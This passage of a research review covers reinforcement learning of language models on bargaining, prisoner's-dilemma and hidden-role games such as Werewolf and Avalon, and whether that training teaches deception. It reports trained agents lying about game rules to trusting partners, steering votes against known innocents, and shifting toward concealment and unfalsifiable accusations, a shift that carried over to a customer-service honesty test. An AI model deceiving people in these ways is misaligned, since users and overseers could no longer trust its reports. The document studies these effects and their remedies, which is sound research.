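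Training may not have been the main cause, either. The 2017 models were small networks that first imitated 5,808 dialogues between people, then learned by reinforcement from their own scores. They practised against a frozen copy of the imitation model because the language drifted away from English when both sides learned. The agent in the example also searched during play. It generated ten candidate messages, simulated five continuations of each and sent the one with the best expected score. Lewis and colleagues explain that imitation alone makes a deceptive message unlikely, since the people in the data were generally honest, but a search for reward can still select one.

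Hard bargaining didn't raise the overall average score in games with people. The agent that combined reinforcement learning with search averaged 8.0 points when it reached a deal, compared with 6.2 for the imitation model. But it reached a deal in only 57.2% of games, compared with 76.5% for the imitation model, so its average across all games was 4.6, close to the imitation model's 4.7.

Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, traced this problem to the training partner, which agreed to almost anything. They used the same small networks and compared the selfish reward with a "fair" one that subtracts three-quarters of the gap between the two players' scores:

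R1 = X − 0.75 |X − Y|

When agents trained with the usual agreeable partner, the fair reward cut failed negotiations with people from 19.8% to 5.2%. But a selfish agent trained against another selfish agent failed only 9.7% of the time, and its human partners averaged 6.18 points, more than with any other agent. Chawla and colleagues did not measure deception, but their results show that the choice of training partner can change behaviour as much as the payoff rule.

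### What newer models add

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the three-way λ comparison on a modern reasoning model, but the finding that training teaches no strategy looks out of date. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model progressed from naive bargaining to sophisticated persuasion and earned more than twice the reward of much larger models, including GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort.

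*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on Deal or No Deal without training them on it. Telling the models to maximise their score made them mislead their partners less, but telling a model to do this is not the same as training it to. The choice of measure also matters, because this game had the highest share of false statements of the four tasks studied but the smallest effect on the accuracy of listeners' beliefs.

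The closest modern evidence on training comes from *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), which trained Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off, to haggle over prices for its own profit. This corresponds to λ = 0. Honesty, which a language model scored from 0 to 4, fell by 0.35 when only the buyer was trained and by up to 0.72 when only the seller was. When one model learned both roles through self-play, the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 or 0.43, depending on the learning rule, in games where neither side knew the other's price limit. More negotiations also failed, so the two sides together gained less than before.

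Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the pursuit of profit alone produces deception. But they also note that the self-play model's messages stayed bland while its offers changed, moving past the price at which the other side should have walked away. The lower honesty scores may therefore partly reflect tougher offers. Without a λ = 1 version, there is no way to tell how much a shared reward would have helped.

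## Training where betrayal pays: the prisoner's dilemma and Trust-and-Split

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) first trained small open models on three games in which each player gains by exploiting the other, but both lose out if both try it. They then kept the games but changed how the models learned, testing a shared reward and a less familiar remedy, a learning rule that takes account of the partner.

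### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows the points Piche and colleagues used, with the row player's points listed first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a player more whatever the partner does, with 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Rational players who meet only once therefore both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. In the iterated version, the same two players play many rounds and remember earlier moves, so each can punish the other for defecting.

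The models played ten rounds per game. The researchers left out the game's name and called the moves A and B so that a model could not simply recall the textbook discussion.

In a second game, Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls, and both know how much each item is worth to the other. Neither game lets the players talk, so a model can learn to exploit its partner but not to lie.

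### A round of Trust-and-Split

Trust-and-Split adds messages and private information. Suppose the program deals rock to Alice and scissors to Bob. Rock beats scissors, so each of the ten coins on offer is worth 10 points to Alice and 1 point to Bob. Each player sees only their own hand, so neither knows yet who values the coins more.

Alice sends one message and Bob sends one back. Both then propose at the same time how many coins to keep. If the proposals add up to ten or less, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise, the program divides the coins in proportion to the requests. The program then reveals both hands and both proposals, and the next round begins with new hands and the other player speaking first.

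The pair scores most if both tell the truth and the player with the lower hand asks for nothing. Alice then gets 100 points and Bob gets 0, but Bob can expect the better hand in half the rounds. If Bob also asks for all ten coins, they get five each, so Alice gets 50 points instead of 100 and Bob gets 5 instead of 0.

Over many rounds, with each player holding the better hand half the time, the row player averages the following points per round under these rules.

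| | Partner yields with the lower hand | Partner always claims everything |
|---|---|---|
| Yield with the lower hand | 50 | 25 |
| Always claim everything | 52.5 | 27.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with an unusually weak temptation to be greedy. A greedy player earns only 2.5 points more per round, whatever the partner does, but when both players are greedy, each loses 22.5 points.

Bob can also lie. If Alice says she has rock, he can reply that he has paper, which beats it. If she believes him, she asks for nothing and he takes all ten coins. He gets 10 points instead of the 5 he would get from honest greed, and she gets nothing instead of 50. He has lied to a partner who had reason to rely on him, since both do well over time if both tell the truth. But the program reveals the lie at the end of the round, and she can respond in the next one.

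### Greedy play under ordinary training

In the ordinary form of training, each copy of the model learned only from its own score. Piche and colleagues calculated advantages much as in other self-play work, by comparing each result with those of parallel games that had the same hands or item values. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

All the models ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model began above 1 point per round, the score for mutual defection, and drifted down towards it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before adopting it, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and went straight to greedy play. In Split No-Comm, the trained agents bid the maximum for every item, including those they valued less.

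The researchers interpret this as training overriding the cooperative habits that language models learn from human text. The models' starting scores are only weak evidence of such habits, because two players choosing at random in the prisoner's dilemma would average 2.25 points each. Cooperation also varies greatly between models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 standard games and reports cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over four generations, the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while the rate for Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Developers therefore can't assume that a model starts out cooperative, and the training results suggest that a cooperative start would offer little protection against this kind of training anyway.

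The greed arises because ordinary training treats the partner's behaviour as fixed, a flaw that Foresight Policy Optimization was designed to correct. In any one batch of games, the copy that claims more coins scores a little higher than the copy that yields, so training reinforces claiming more. The same update also makes the partner greedier, which lowers scores by far more than the claim raised them, but the calculation doesn't link this loss to the claim. Retaliation could provide that link by lowering the traitor's later scores, but only if the partner already retaliates reliably.

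### Did the agents lie?

In Trust-and-Split, the agents that trained against copies of themselves told the truth about their hands, but then both claimed all the coins.

The models' honesty is less reassuring than it seems, because once a partner claims ten coins whatever message it receives, lying earns no more reward than telling the truth, and training does not favour it. The result resembles Crawford's babbling in that listeners ignored the messages. The models may have told the truth only out of a leftover habit that did not reduce their reward.

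The agents did make false statements when they trained against a partner that acted on their messages. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against fixed copies of two OpenAI models, GPT-5 nano and the larger open model GPT-OSS-120B. Against GPT-5 nano, the learner scored poorly at first, began to exploit its opponent after about 150 training steps and then kept increasing its lead. In the printed examples, the learner misstates which hand wins, such as by claiming that scissors beats rock, and asks for the larger share. Both opponents accepted these claims. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning covered the arithmetic of the split but not the possibility that its partner was lying.

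These were false statements about the rules rather than about a hidden hand, so the opponents could have caught them. A model this small might have made the first one by mistake, but because it earned reward, training would have strengthened it whether or not it was deliberate. The researchers say only that this happened "sometimes" and give no rate. They also ran the GPT-5 nano experiment only once and set both opponents to low reasoning effort, so an opponent that reasoned for longer might have resisted.

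GPT-5 nano was the least cooperative model in Affonso's tests, so excessive cooperation probably doesn't explain its losses. A model that tends not to cooperate can still treat a false statement as true.

The experiment therefore shows greed under self-play and at least some lying against a trusting partner. The payoffs were the same in both cases, but only the trusting partner acted on what it was told.

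### Rewarding the sum of the scores

The simplest remedy is to give each player the total of both scores, as Liao and colleagues did with λ = 1. Bob then has no reason to take coins from Alice, because each coin he takes lowers the total by 9 points. Models trained this way on Trust-and-Split reached the highest possible joint score with one another.

But they had no defense against greedy agents. Under the game's rules, a cooperator who always yields with the lower hand averages 25 points per round against a greedy partner, who averages 52.5. If the greedy partner also lies successfully whenever it has the lower hand, the cooperator gets nothing. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) describes a similar pattern in earlier studies, where ethical constraints encouraged cooperation but could make models easier for self-interested agents to exploit.

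Unconditional cooperation also rewards partners for defecting. Over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects against an unconditional cooperator collects 50 points, compared with 30 for cooperating, so a partner that learns from experience will learn to defect. This matters once a model has to bargain with other people's agents, but not while it works only with copies of itself.

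Tit-for-tat, a well-known alternative, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Against this strategy, a constant defector scores 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, or 14 in total. It would have scored 30 by cooperating throughout. The tit-for-tat player loses only the first round and finishes with 9 points, one fewer than if it had defected from the start.

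### Advantage Alignment

The other remedy leaves each player with its own score and changes the learning rule. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, developed it for small networks, and Piche and colleagues adapted it to language models. For what player 1 did in round t, ordinary training uses the advantage A¹ₜ as the credit. Advantage Alignment uses

credit = A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ (γA¹ₜ₋₁ + γ²A¹ₜ₋₂ + …)

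A²ₜ is the partner's advantage in the same round. The bracket adds up player 1's advantages in earlier rounds, with recent ones counting more because γ is below 1. β sets the strength of the whole correction, so setting it to 0 gives ordinary training.

The bracket roughly records how the partner has treated player 1. The rule favours actions that help the partner when the bracket is positive and actions that hurt the partner when it is negative.

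This example uses the prisoner's dilemma settings, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and assumes one earlier round, in which player 1's advantage was either +2 or −2. Player 1 can now be generous, losing 1 while its partner gains 2, or selfish, gaining 1 while its partner loses 2. The table shows the credit for each choice.

| Earlier round | Choice now | Ordinary credit | With Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
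| Went well (+2) | Generous | −1 | +0.62 |
| Went well (+2) | Selfish | +1 | −0.62 |
| Went badly (−2) | Generous | −1 | −2.62 |
| Went badly (−2) | Selfish | +1 | +2.62 |

Ordinary training favours the selfish choice every time, while Advantage Alignment favours generosity after a good round and retaliation after a bad one, which is roughly tit-for-tat.

The formula comes from assuming that the partner tries to maximise its own score and chooses an action more often the more it expects to gain from it. Player 1 can then influence the partner by changing what the partner's actions earn. If treating player 1 well reliably brings a reward later, a self-interested partner will learn to do so.

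Duque and colleagues also proved that the extra term vanishes when both players are at an equilibrium, meaning that neither could gain by changing strategy alone. The term therefore doesn't push players away from a good equilibrium. But constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, so the term can't move players toward cooperation once both always defect.

### Cooperation that resists exploitation

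Piche and colleagues trained eight models with Advantage Alignment on each game. On average, the prisoner's dilemma models cooperated with one another and with an opponent that always cooperated, and they lost little more than the first round to one that always defected. In Split No-Comm, the models earned about 86% of what full cooperation would give. The paper's first version describes their strategy in that game as closer to permanent retaliation after a single defection, but the revised version includes a game in which the agent retaliates for two rounds and then forgives.

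In Trust-and-Split, the models cooperated with one another and with the agents trained on the sum of scores, but almost always defected against greedy agents. The researchers then froze one of these models and trained a new agent to maximize its own score against it, as they had done with GPT-5 nano. This time the new agent could not gain an advantage and learned to cooperate.

The Trust-and-Split models learned to ask for nearly all the coins when they had the better hand and nearly none when they had the worse one. Since neither player can see the other's hand, this requires accurate messages. The paper doesn't measure honesty separately, but the pattern suggests that these models told the truth and acted on what they were told, whereas the greedy models had told the truth but didn't use each other's information.

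The method sometimes fails. Two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs ended in constant greed, as did two of the Split No-Comm runs, and one prisoner's dilemma run was unstable. Piche and colleagues attribute the failures to a growing mismatch between the probabilities the model used when it wrote its moves and those the training step calculated. This corrupted the updates until the model's language drifted and it stopped following the required format.

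The correction's strength, β, also has to be tuned, because the models turn greedy if it is too low. If it is too high, the correction outweighs each player's own score, and the models can inflate the correction by doing badly themselves, since the product of two negative advantages is positive. The researchers used the smallest value that reliably avoided greed, 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma and 2 for Trust-and-Split. A Trust-and-Split run took about 48 hours on one H100 chip under either rule, so computing time is less of an obstacle.

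A game that tempts players to betray therefore does not necessarily teach them to betray. To check that the new learning rule was responsible for the cooperation, the researchers changed only that rule, by setting β to 0. They kept the same payoffs and the same pool of the model's earlier versions, which served as its partner in half of the games. In the three runs shown, the model did not learn to cooperate.

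Reciprocity may work as a safeguard only while the partner can retaliate. In Affonso's repeated games, the newest Google models cooperated until punishment was impossible, then always defected. Anthropic's frontier models still cooperated 57% of the time in the final round.

### Changing the partners instead

Ordinary training can also produce cooperation if the partners are varied enough. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models with no human language on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple players with randomly chosen habits, such as cooperating 70% of the time after a mutual defection. It had to work out what kind of partner it faced from the moves alone. The agents learned to cooperate with each other, even though they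 were trained with a standard algorithm that considered only each agent's own score. They ended up defecting against each other when the random players were removed or when they were told who their partner was.

An agent that adapts to its partner during a game is open to extortion, in which the partner pushes it to keep cooperating while taking the larger share. When Weis and colleagues froze an adaptable agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. A developer who stopped training at this point would have an extortionate agent. When two such agents trained together, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both ended up cooperative.

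The pool of earlier model versions in Trust-and-Split was also meant to provide variety, but it was not enough without Advantage Alignment. Past copies of a model that is turning greedy are probably too similar to one another.

### Reasoning and behaviour outside the games

Piche and colleagues report no mathematics or science scores and no tests of behaviour outside the three games. Their work therefore can't show whether Advantage Alignment preserves the reasoning gains that make games attractive for training, or whether the greedy models became less trustworthy in other tasks.

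The nearest evidence on reasoning comes from *GIFT* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on one-shot games given as payoff tables, including the prisoner's dilemma. Training rewarded equilibrium play, which in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma means defecting. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 54.6% to 58.2% on MATH500, or 18 more problems out of 500, and from 40.2% to 44.5% on MMLU-Pro. The same model trained on Tic-Tac-Toe instead reached 46.4% on MMLU-Pro but fell to 49.8% on MATH500. Reasoning can thus improve after training on games with a temptation to defect, but nothing in these results suggests that the temptation caused the improvement. The players exchanged no messages, and *GIFT* did not measure honesty.

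*MoralReason* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Tennant and colleagues trained a language model on games with rewards based on moral theories. The model's moral behaviour carried over to other games, but these were so similar to the training games that the result provides little evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

### How untrained models keep their deals

All these dilemmas have two players, so a betrayed player knows whom to punish and has no other partner to choose. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models, without further training, in a four-player war game based on *Risk*. Each player has a secret pair of regions to conquer, and the first to hold both wins. Players can make private deals, but nothing enforces them.

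Forty people played 82 games, each against three AI opponents, and the researchers ran AI-only games from the same starting positions. People kept 65.4% of their agreements. A mixture of six models kept 70.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7%, clearly more than people did. But another model, judging partly by the models' private notes, found deception in 20% of the mixed group's negotiations and 31% of Gemini's. There is no comparable rate for people because they left no such notes.

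O'Neill and colleagues then changed the models' instructions. With the standard prompt, the mixed agents won 36 of 162 games. When told to deceive where necessary, they won 53, while their rate of deception rose from 21% to 83% and the share of agreements they kept fell from 71% to 62%. But agents told to seek more military support from other players achieved most of the same improvement, winning 50 games with hardly any increase in deception.

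## Hidden-role games such as Avalon and Werewolf

Agents in that war game had an alternative to deception, but in a hidden-role game one side has none.

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on six-player Werewolf. The two werewolves know each other, while the four villagers start out knowing only their own roles. Each night the werewolves kill one player, and one villager, the Seer, learns whether a chosen player is a werewolf. Each day the survivors speak in turn and vote to execute one player. The villagers win when both werewolves are dead, and the werewolves win when they make up at least half of the survivors.

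All players stay in the game throughout Avalon's missions. For each mission, a leader proposes a team and everyone votes on it. Each member of an approved team secretly plays a success or fail card, and a single fail card usually makes the mission fail. This repeats until one side has won three missions, as *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) explains. One good player, Merlin, knows who is evil. If the good side completes three missions, an evil player called the Assassin can still win by naming Merlin.

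A werewolf who admits to being one will be voted out in the next vote, so it has to pass as a villager. The other players can't protect themselves by trusting nobody. In a five-player mission game with two evil players, a good leader who picks companions at random gets an all-good team half the time if the team has two players, but only one time in six if it has three. To do better, the leader has to rely on what the other players say and how they vote.

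*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) includes a short game in which the killer wins mainly by casting doubt on a true statement. Bob, the killer, has murdered Charlie. The detective, Diana, truthfully tells the last villager, Alice, that Bob did it. Bob calls this "suspiciously convenient" and says he will vote against Diana. Alice writes that she is leaning towards believing Diana but then votes against her, and Bob wins.

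### Rewarding only the win

The simplest way to train on these games is to give a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tried this on six hidden-role games in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*. The model being trained played one seat, in a role that changed from game to game, and fixed models played the rest.

The results were noisy. In Avalon, the average reward rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, but was only 0.25 over the whole run. In Werewolf, it peaked near 0.88 and ended near 0.38. Secret Hitler, in which elections and policies leave a public record, had the highest final reward, about 0.63. But its average over the run was 0.61, so the model may not have learned much there either.

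Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the reward. A villager can identify the werewolf, argue well and still lose because the others vote badly. Training then makes the model less likely to argue that way again, along with everything else it did in that game. Some of the noise in the reward may also come from the random assignment of roles, since some roles are easier to win with than others.

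When the learner played one Avalon role throughout, only the Assassin clearly improved. The Assassin's result often depends on one inference, the identity of Merlin, so a win is better evidence of good reasoning than a win in another role. The trained Assassin mostly sent short messages of agreement during the missions and concentrated on the final guess.

Win-only rewards can work better than this, however. He and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the winning turns of stronger models, which raised its win rate against Gemma-3-27B from 33% to 57%. Training with win-only rewards on Werewolf and two similar games then raised it to 81%. Each update used 288 games, with 36 deals played eight times each, so much of the luck of the deal cancelled out. Neither paper tests which of these differences mattered.

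In most of this training, only one player in each game was learning. Its teammates were frozen copies of the model, and Gemma played the other side. Self-play was less stable. A model that played both sides reached 69% on the training games after 40 steps, but near step 90 its messages began running to the length limit, and a restart didn't fix this.

### Separate rewards for reading and influence

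Zhang and colleagues got steadier results by rewarding parts of good play one at a time. To train what they call social reading, they show the model part of a game and have it predict which side each player is on. The program dealt the roles, so it can score the prediction immediately, and the reward doesn't depend on the model winning or persuading anyone.

For social influence, the program checks whether other players' actions match the model's goal. In one task, the model plays the Minion in One Night Werewolf, a shorter version of the game. The Minion knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the Werewolf does. The model chooses another player to target and earns reward when the others vote for that player instead of the Werewolf. In the other task, Avalon players vote on a proposed team, read one message from the model and vote again. The change between the two votes shows the message's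 effect.

The table gives the results for five small models. The reading columns show accuracy before and after training. The influence columns show how much more often the votes went the way the model intended, apparently in percentage points.

| Model | Reading, Avalon | Reading, Werewolf | Vote steering | Team approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 → 0.78 | 0.46 → 0.65 | +11.8 | +21.3 |
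| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.47 → 0.65 | +3.2 | +12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.33 → 0.44 | +2.1 | +10.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 → 0.69 | 0.29 → 0.50 | +5.8 | +18.1 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Run unfinished | 0.29 → 0.38 | +28.7 | +16.3 |

Some of the improvement in Avalon could come from learning that most players are good. In a five-player game with two evil players, calling everyone good gives an accuracy of 0.6, which is higher than some of these models scored at first. But Qwen2.5-7B also learned to use evidence. Its accuracy at the second mission rose from 0.48 to 0.85, and in Werewolf it improved far more on day three (0.34 to 0.75) than on day one (0.42 to 0.53), when there is little evidence.

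Gains on vote steering varied most between models, from 2.1 points for Qwen3-4B to 28.7 for DeepSeek-7B. However, four runs of Qwen2.5-7B ranged from 7.0 to 26.3, so these figures are a poor basis for ranking the models. Vote steering directly rewards the Minion for turning players against someone it knows is not the Werewolf, which makes it an unusually pure case of rewarded betrayal. Four of the five models gained more on team approval than on vote steering, and team approval doesn't require deception, since a good player can honestly argue for a sound team.

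For full games, Zhang and colleagues let one model play every seat on a side and combined the rewards:

R = λ₁ × reading + λ₂ × influence + λ₃ × useful events − penalties

Training rewards useful events, such as voting out an opponent, and penalizes invalid moves and forbidden disclosures of private information. Winning itself earns no reward, yet the win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95% in nine-player Werewolf and from near zero to roughly 70% in Avalon. The trained Werewolf villagers also won between 72% and 96% of 100 games against each of nine models playing the wolves.

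Villagers earn the influence reward when others follow them in voting out a werewolf, and werewolves earn it when villagers suspect one another. A developer can therefore train only the village seats, or set λ₂ to zero and reward the model only for reading other players, while a fixed model plays the werewolves. The model in training then practices on the werewolves' lies, but training doesn't make those lies more effective. *AVCORP* (2026) provides Avalon material for training lie detectors, with labels for the tactics in players' statements and reasoning about what the players believe.

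Training only villagers doesn't guarantee honesty, though. The influence reward depends on who gets the votes, so a villager can still earn it by falsely claiming to be the Seer and getting a werewolf executed. The penalty for disclosure also needs care because it teaches the model to keep secrets, even if they are only the ones the rules protect.

Another weakness of the reading reward is that it scores guesses about roles, not about statements. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers in 150 games of Chinese Werewolf between language models. The wolves used more words expressing both certainty and uncertainty. A model could learn to spot wolves by such habits without working out which claims are false. Cui and colleagues also caution that wolves can state facts and villagers can be mistaken, so a role label doesn't show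 that a statement is a lie.

Zhang and colleagues also collected blind ratings of full Werewolf games on a five-point scale. Overall value rose from 1.43 to 2.52 after training, a clear improvement but still a low score. The rating for human-like play rose only from 1.64 to 2.00, which could be chance. The paper attributes all 178 ratings to people, but one of its checks removes games in which the opponent shared the evaluator's model family. This suggests that a language model gave some of the ratings. The raters did not score honesty, and the paper reports no tests outside the games.

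### Does skill at reading others make a better liar?

Rewarding a model only for inferring what other players believe may still train part of the skill of deception, because a player who knows what others believe also knows which lies they will accept. Inference can also win the game for the evil side in Avalon, where the Assassin can win by identifying Merlin.

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that persuasion depends on understanding the other players. They told models on the village side, without training them, to infer roles, to plan their influence on others, or to do both. Qwen3-4B won 21% of games with neither instruction, 12% when it only planned its influence, and 34% when it did both. When it planned its influence without inferring roles, it probably turned the village against the wrong people. A werewolf already knows who its enemies are, but it would still benefit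 from knowing whom they suspect.

A model can nevertheless learn one of these skills well and the other poorly. DeepSeek-7B improved least at reading Werewolf games and most at steering votes. Those results come from separate training runs, so they don't show how learning one skill affects the other.

Costa and Vicente measured the skills in ten models without training them. Their game leaves three players, and they predict the killer's chance of winning, p, from one number for each:

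log(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

Here m is the killer's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is the villager's skill at detecting. If m and d are equal, the villager can only guess, and p is one half. If m exceeds d by 1, the killer wins 73% of the time when v is 1 and 88% when v is 2. So v actually measures how strongly the villager responds to the more convincing speaker, and a high v helps the killer when the killer is more convincing.

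Grok 3 Mini was best at detecting the killer, voting correctly 85.7% of the time, while GPT-5 Mini was best at disclosing. Claude Sonnet 4 detected the killer only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. *SocialGym* (2026), the 22-game collection that He and colleagues drew from, also found that models rank differently depending on their role. A model's skill on one side of these games is therefore a poor predictor of its skill on the other.

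He et al. provide the closest evidence on training, because their model practised both identifying hidden roles and concealing its own. The table shows its win rates on each side in six games, including three it had not trained on. Qwen3.8-27B did not appear in training.

| Role and opponent | Before win-only training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the hidden side, against Gemma-3-27B | 44.4% | 61.1% |
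| Finding the hidden side, against Qwen3.8-27B | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hiding, against Gemma-3-27B | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hiding, against Qwen3.8-27B | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The model got better at finding hidden players whoever they were, but it got better at hiding only from the opponent it had trained against. If getting better at detecting hidden players automatically made a model better at deceiving others, the results in the last row should have improved too.

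That is reassuring about general skill at deception, but less so about the willingness to deceive. When the model was hiding its role, the share of its speeches that accused a player it knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 34%, and to 40% with longer training. Statements of fact that it knew to be false fell from 13% to 8%. Players can use the game record to disprove a false statement of fact but not a suspicion, so the model moved towards lies that are harder to catch. He and colleagues found a similar shift outside the games. A developer who counted only false statements of fact would wrongly conclude that the model had become more honest.

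A more direct test would train a model only to read others and then seat it as a werewolf. Neither team reports one.

### Do games of concealment improve general reasoning?

He et al. tested transfer to other games but not to mathematics or science. Their trained models' overall ratings across 17 games rose, but the improvement came from hidden-role games and, for two of the three model sizes, bargaining. Ratings in the other kinds of game didn't change significantly.

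The older evidence comes from *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a method called SPAG. SPAG trains models on Adversarial Taboo, the game also used in the later FoPO experiments. An attacker, who must not say a secret word, tries to trick a defender into saying it. The defender gets one guess at the word and loses if the guess is wrong. If five turns pass without a result, the game is a draw. A program checks for the word and its grammatical forms, so training needs no human or model as judge.

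The program divides the winner's +1 and the loser's −1 among their turns, with each turn worth 0.8 times as much as the next. In a three-turn game, the winner's turns earn about 0.26, 0.33 and 0.41. The idea is that later messages are closer to the slip or guess that decides the game.

Cheng and colleagues first trained two models to imitate GPT-4's games, then ran up to three rounds of self-play in which the models learned only from the winning side. The table gives the models' geometric mean score over eight tests of reasoning and general knowledge.

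| Training | Llama 2 7B | Baichuan 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| Imitation of GPT-4 at Taboo | 50.22 | 55.45 |
| Imitation, then ordinary instruction data | 51.20 | 55.80 |
| Imitation, then one round of self-play | 51.69 | 56.09 |
| Imitation, then three rounds of self-play | 52.58 | 56.75 |

The total gains are 3.4 and 2.5 points, but self-play accounts for only part of them. Each round of self-play also mixed in ordinary instruction data, so the third row is the fairest comparison for the first round. Compared with that row, self-play added 0.5 points for Llama and 0.3 for Baichuan.

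Cheng and colleagues also trained Llama on two question-and-answer games without an opponent, Twenty Questions and Guess My City. It scored 47.79 after the first and 48.78 after the second, both below its starting score, and they conclude that adversarial games are better for reasoning. But the Twenty Questions model had already fallen to 46.43 while imitating GPT-4, and self-play then raised it by 1.36 points, compared with 1.47 for the first round of self-play at Taboo. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the effect of the imitation data than about the value of having an opponent. Guess My City did get worse with self-play, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to its narrow subject matter.

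They also warn that they did not study whether the models learned to bluff or cheat. In Taboo, the defender at least knows who the opponent is.

*Vision-Zero* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained models that handle both images and text on a game of "Who Is the Spy?". Four civilians see a picture and the spy sees a blank image. Each player gives two clues about the picture, so the spy has to pretend to have seen it. The civilians then vote on who the spy is.

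The game has separate rewards for concealment and detection. For the clues, the spy earns

−0.1 × (votes for the spy − average votes per civilian)

and the civilians together earn the opposite. If three civilians vote for the spy and one for another civilian, the spy gets −0.1 × (3 − 0.25), or about −0.28. If all four vote for civilians, the spy gets +0.1. For the vote itself, a civilian earns 1 for naming the spy, −1 for naming someone else and −0.5 for admitting uncertainty. A random guess among the four other players also averages −0.5, so guessing pays only when the clues have told the civilian something. Training switches to the clues when the spy becomes too easy to find, and back to the votes when the spy becomes too hard to find.

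Training on a hidden-role game raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on six tests of visual mathematics and reasoning from 41.1 to between 44.3 and 44.5, depending on the pictures used. Two InternVL3 models gained 1.8 and 1.6 points. In the same comparison, a version of the Qwen model trained on Snake and rotation puzzles, which have no hidden roles, reached 43.0. Hidden roles are therefore not necessary for this kind of gain, but the two training methods differ in too many ways to show what hidden roles add.

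Wang, Liu and colleagues also trained models on each part of the game alone. On LogicVista, a test of visual reasoning, the model trained only on voting scored about 1 point below the full method, and the model trained only on giving clues scored about 2 points below. The full method had gained 2.6 to 4.0 points on that test, so a model rewarded only for detection, not for fooling the other players, seems to have kept more than half of the improvement. This is a single comparison, and a difference of 1 point could easily be chance.

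## Whether rewarded lying spreads to other tasks

Hidden-role games reward lying, and training on them changes how a model deceives the other players. Developers have more reason to worry about whether the model then lies more in tasks where lying was not rewarded, such as answering a customer or reporting on its own work.

A good test would measure honesty outside the game before and after training. It would also include a comparison model trained for as long on a game that doesn't reward lying, because any long training run can change how a model talks. None of the experiments described so far does both. SPIRAL's Truth and Deception score counts wins, the Minion's reward for steering votes measures success inside the game, and nobody tested the greedy dilemma players on anything else.

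### Werewolf players as assistants

He and colleagues appear to have published the only before-and-after test. They took the Qwen3-4B model they had trained on Werewolf and two similar games and tested it on AI-LieDar, a set of simulated conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. In one, a customer asks about a product with a known zipper fault. A language model judged whether the assistant told the truth, lied partially by concealing or equivocating, or stated an outright falsehood. The table gives the percentages for 290 dialogues.

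| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5 | 22.4 | 62.1 |
| After imitating winning players | 26.2 | 27.2 | 46.6 |
| After 180 steps of win-only rewards | 20.8 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| After 240 steps | 23.9 | 45.3 | 30.8 |

Outright falsehoods fell by half, so training on games in which one side has to lie did not make this model state more falsehoods elsewhere. But the win-only rewards didn't make it more truthful either. Between the second row and the last, falsehoods fell by 15.9 points, while partial lies, which still leave the customer unaware of the faulty zipper, rose by 18.1. The small drop in truthful answers could be chance.

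The model had shifted the same way inside the games, towards accusations that nobody could disprove. A preference for deception that is hard to refute seems to have spread to other tasks.

Without a comparison model, though, there is no way to tell whether rewarded lying caused the shift. About half of the fall in falsehoods came from the imitation stage, when the model copied GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B and may have picked up some of their habits. Its replies also shrank from 672 to 371 characters, which leaves less room for false claims. The model trained as a villager as well as a werewolf, and villagers win by sharing what they know, so honesty it learned as a villager could have offset dishonesty it learned as a werewolf. GPT-6-Luna both played the human and judged the answers, so the rates are comparable only with one another.

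### Training to win over an audience

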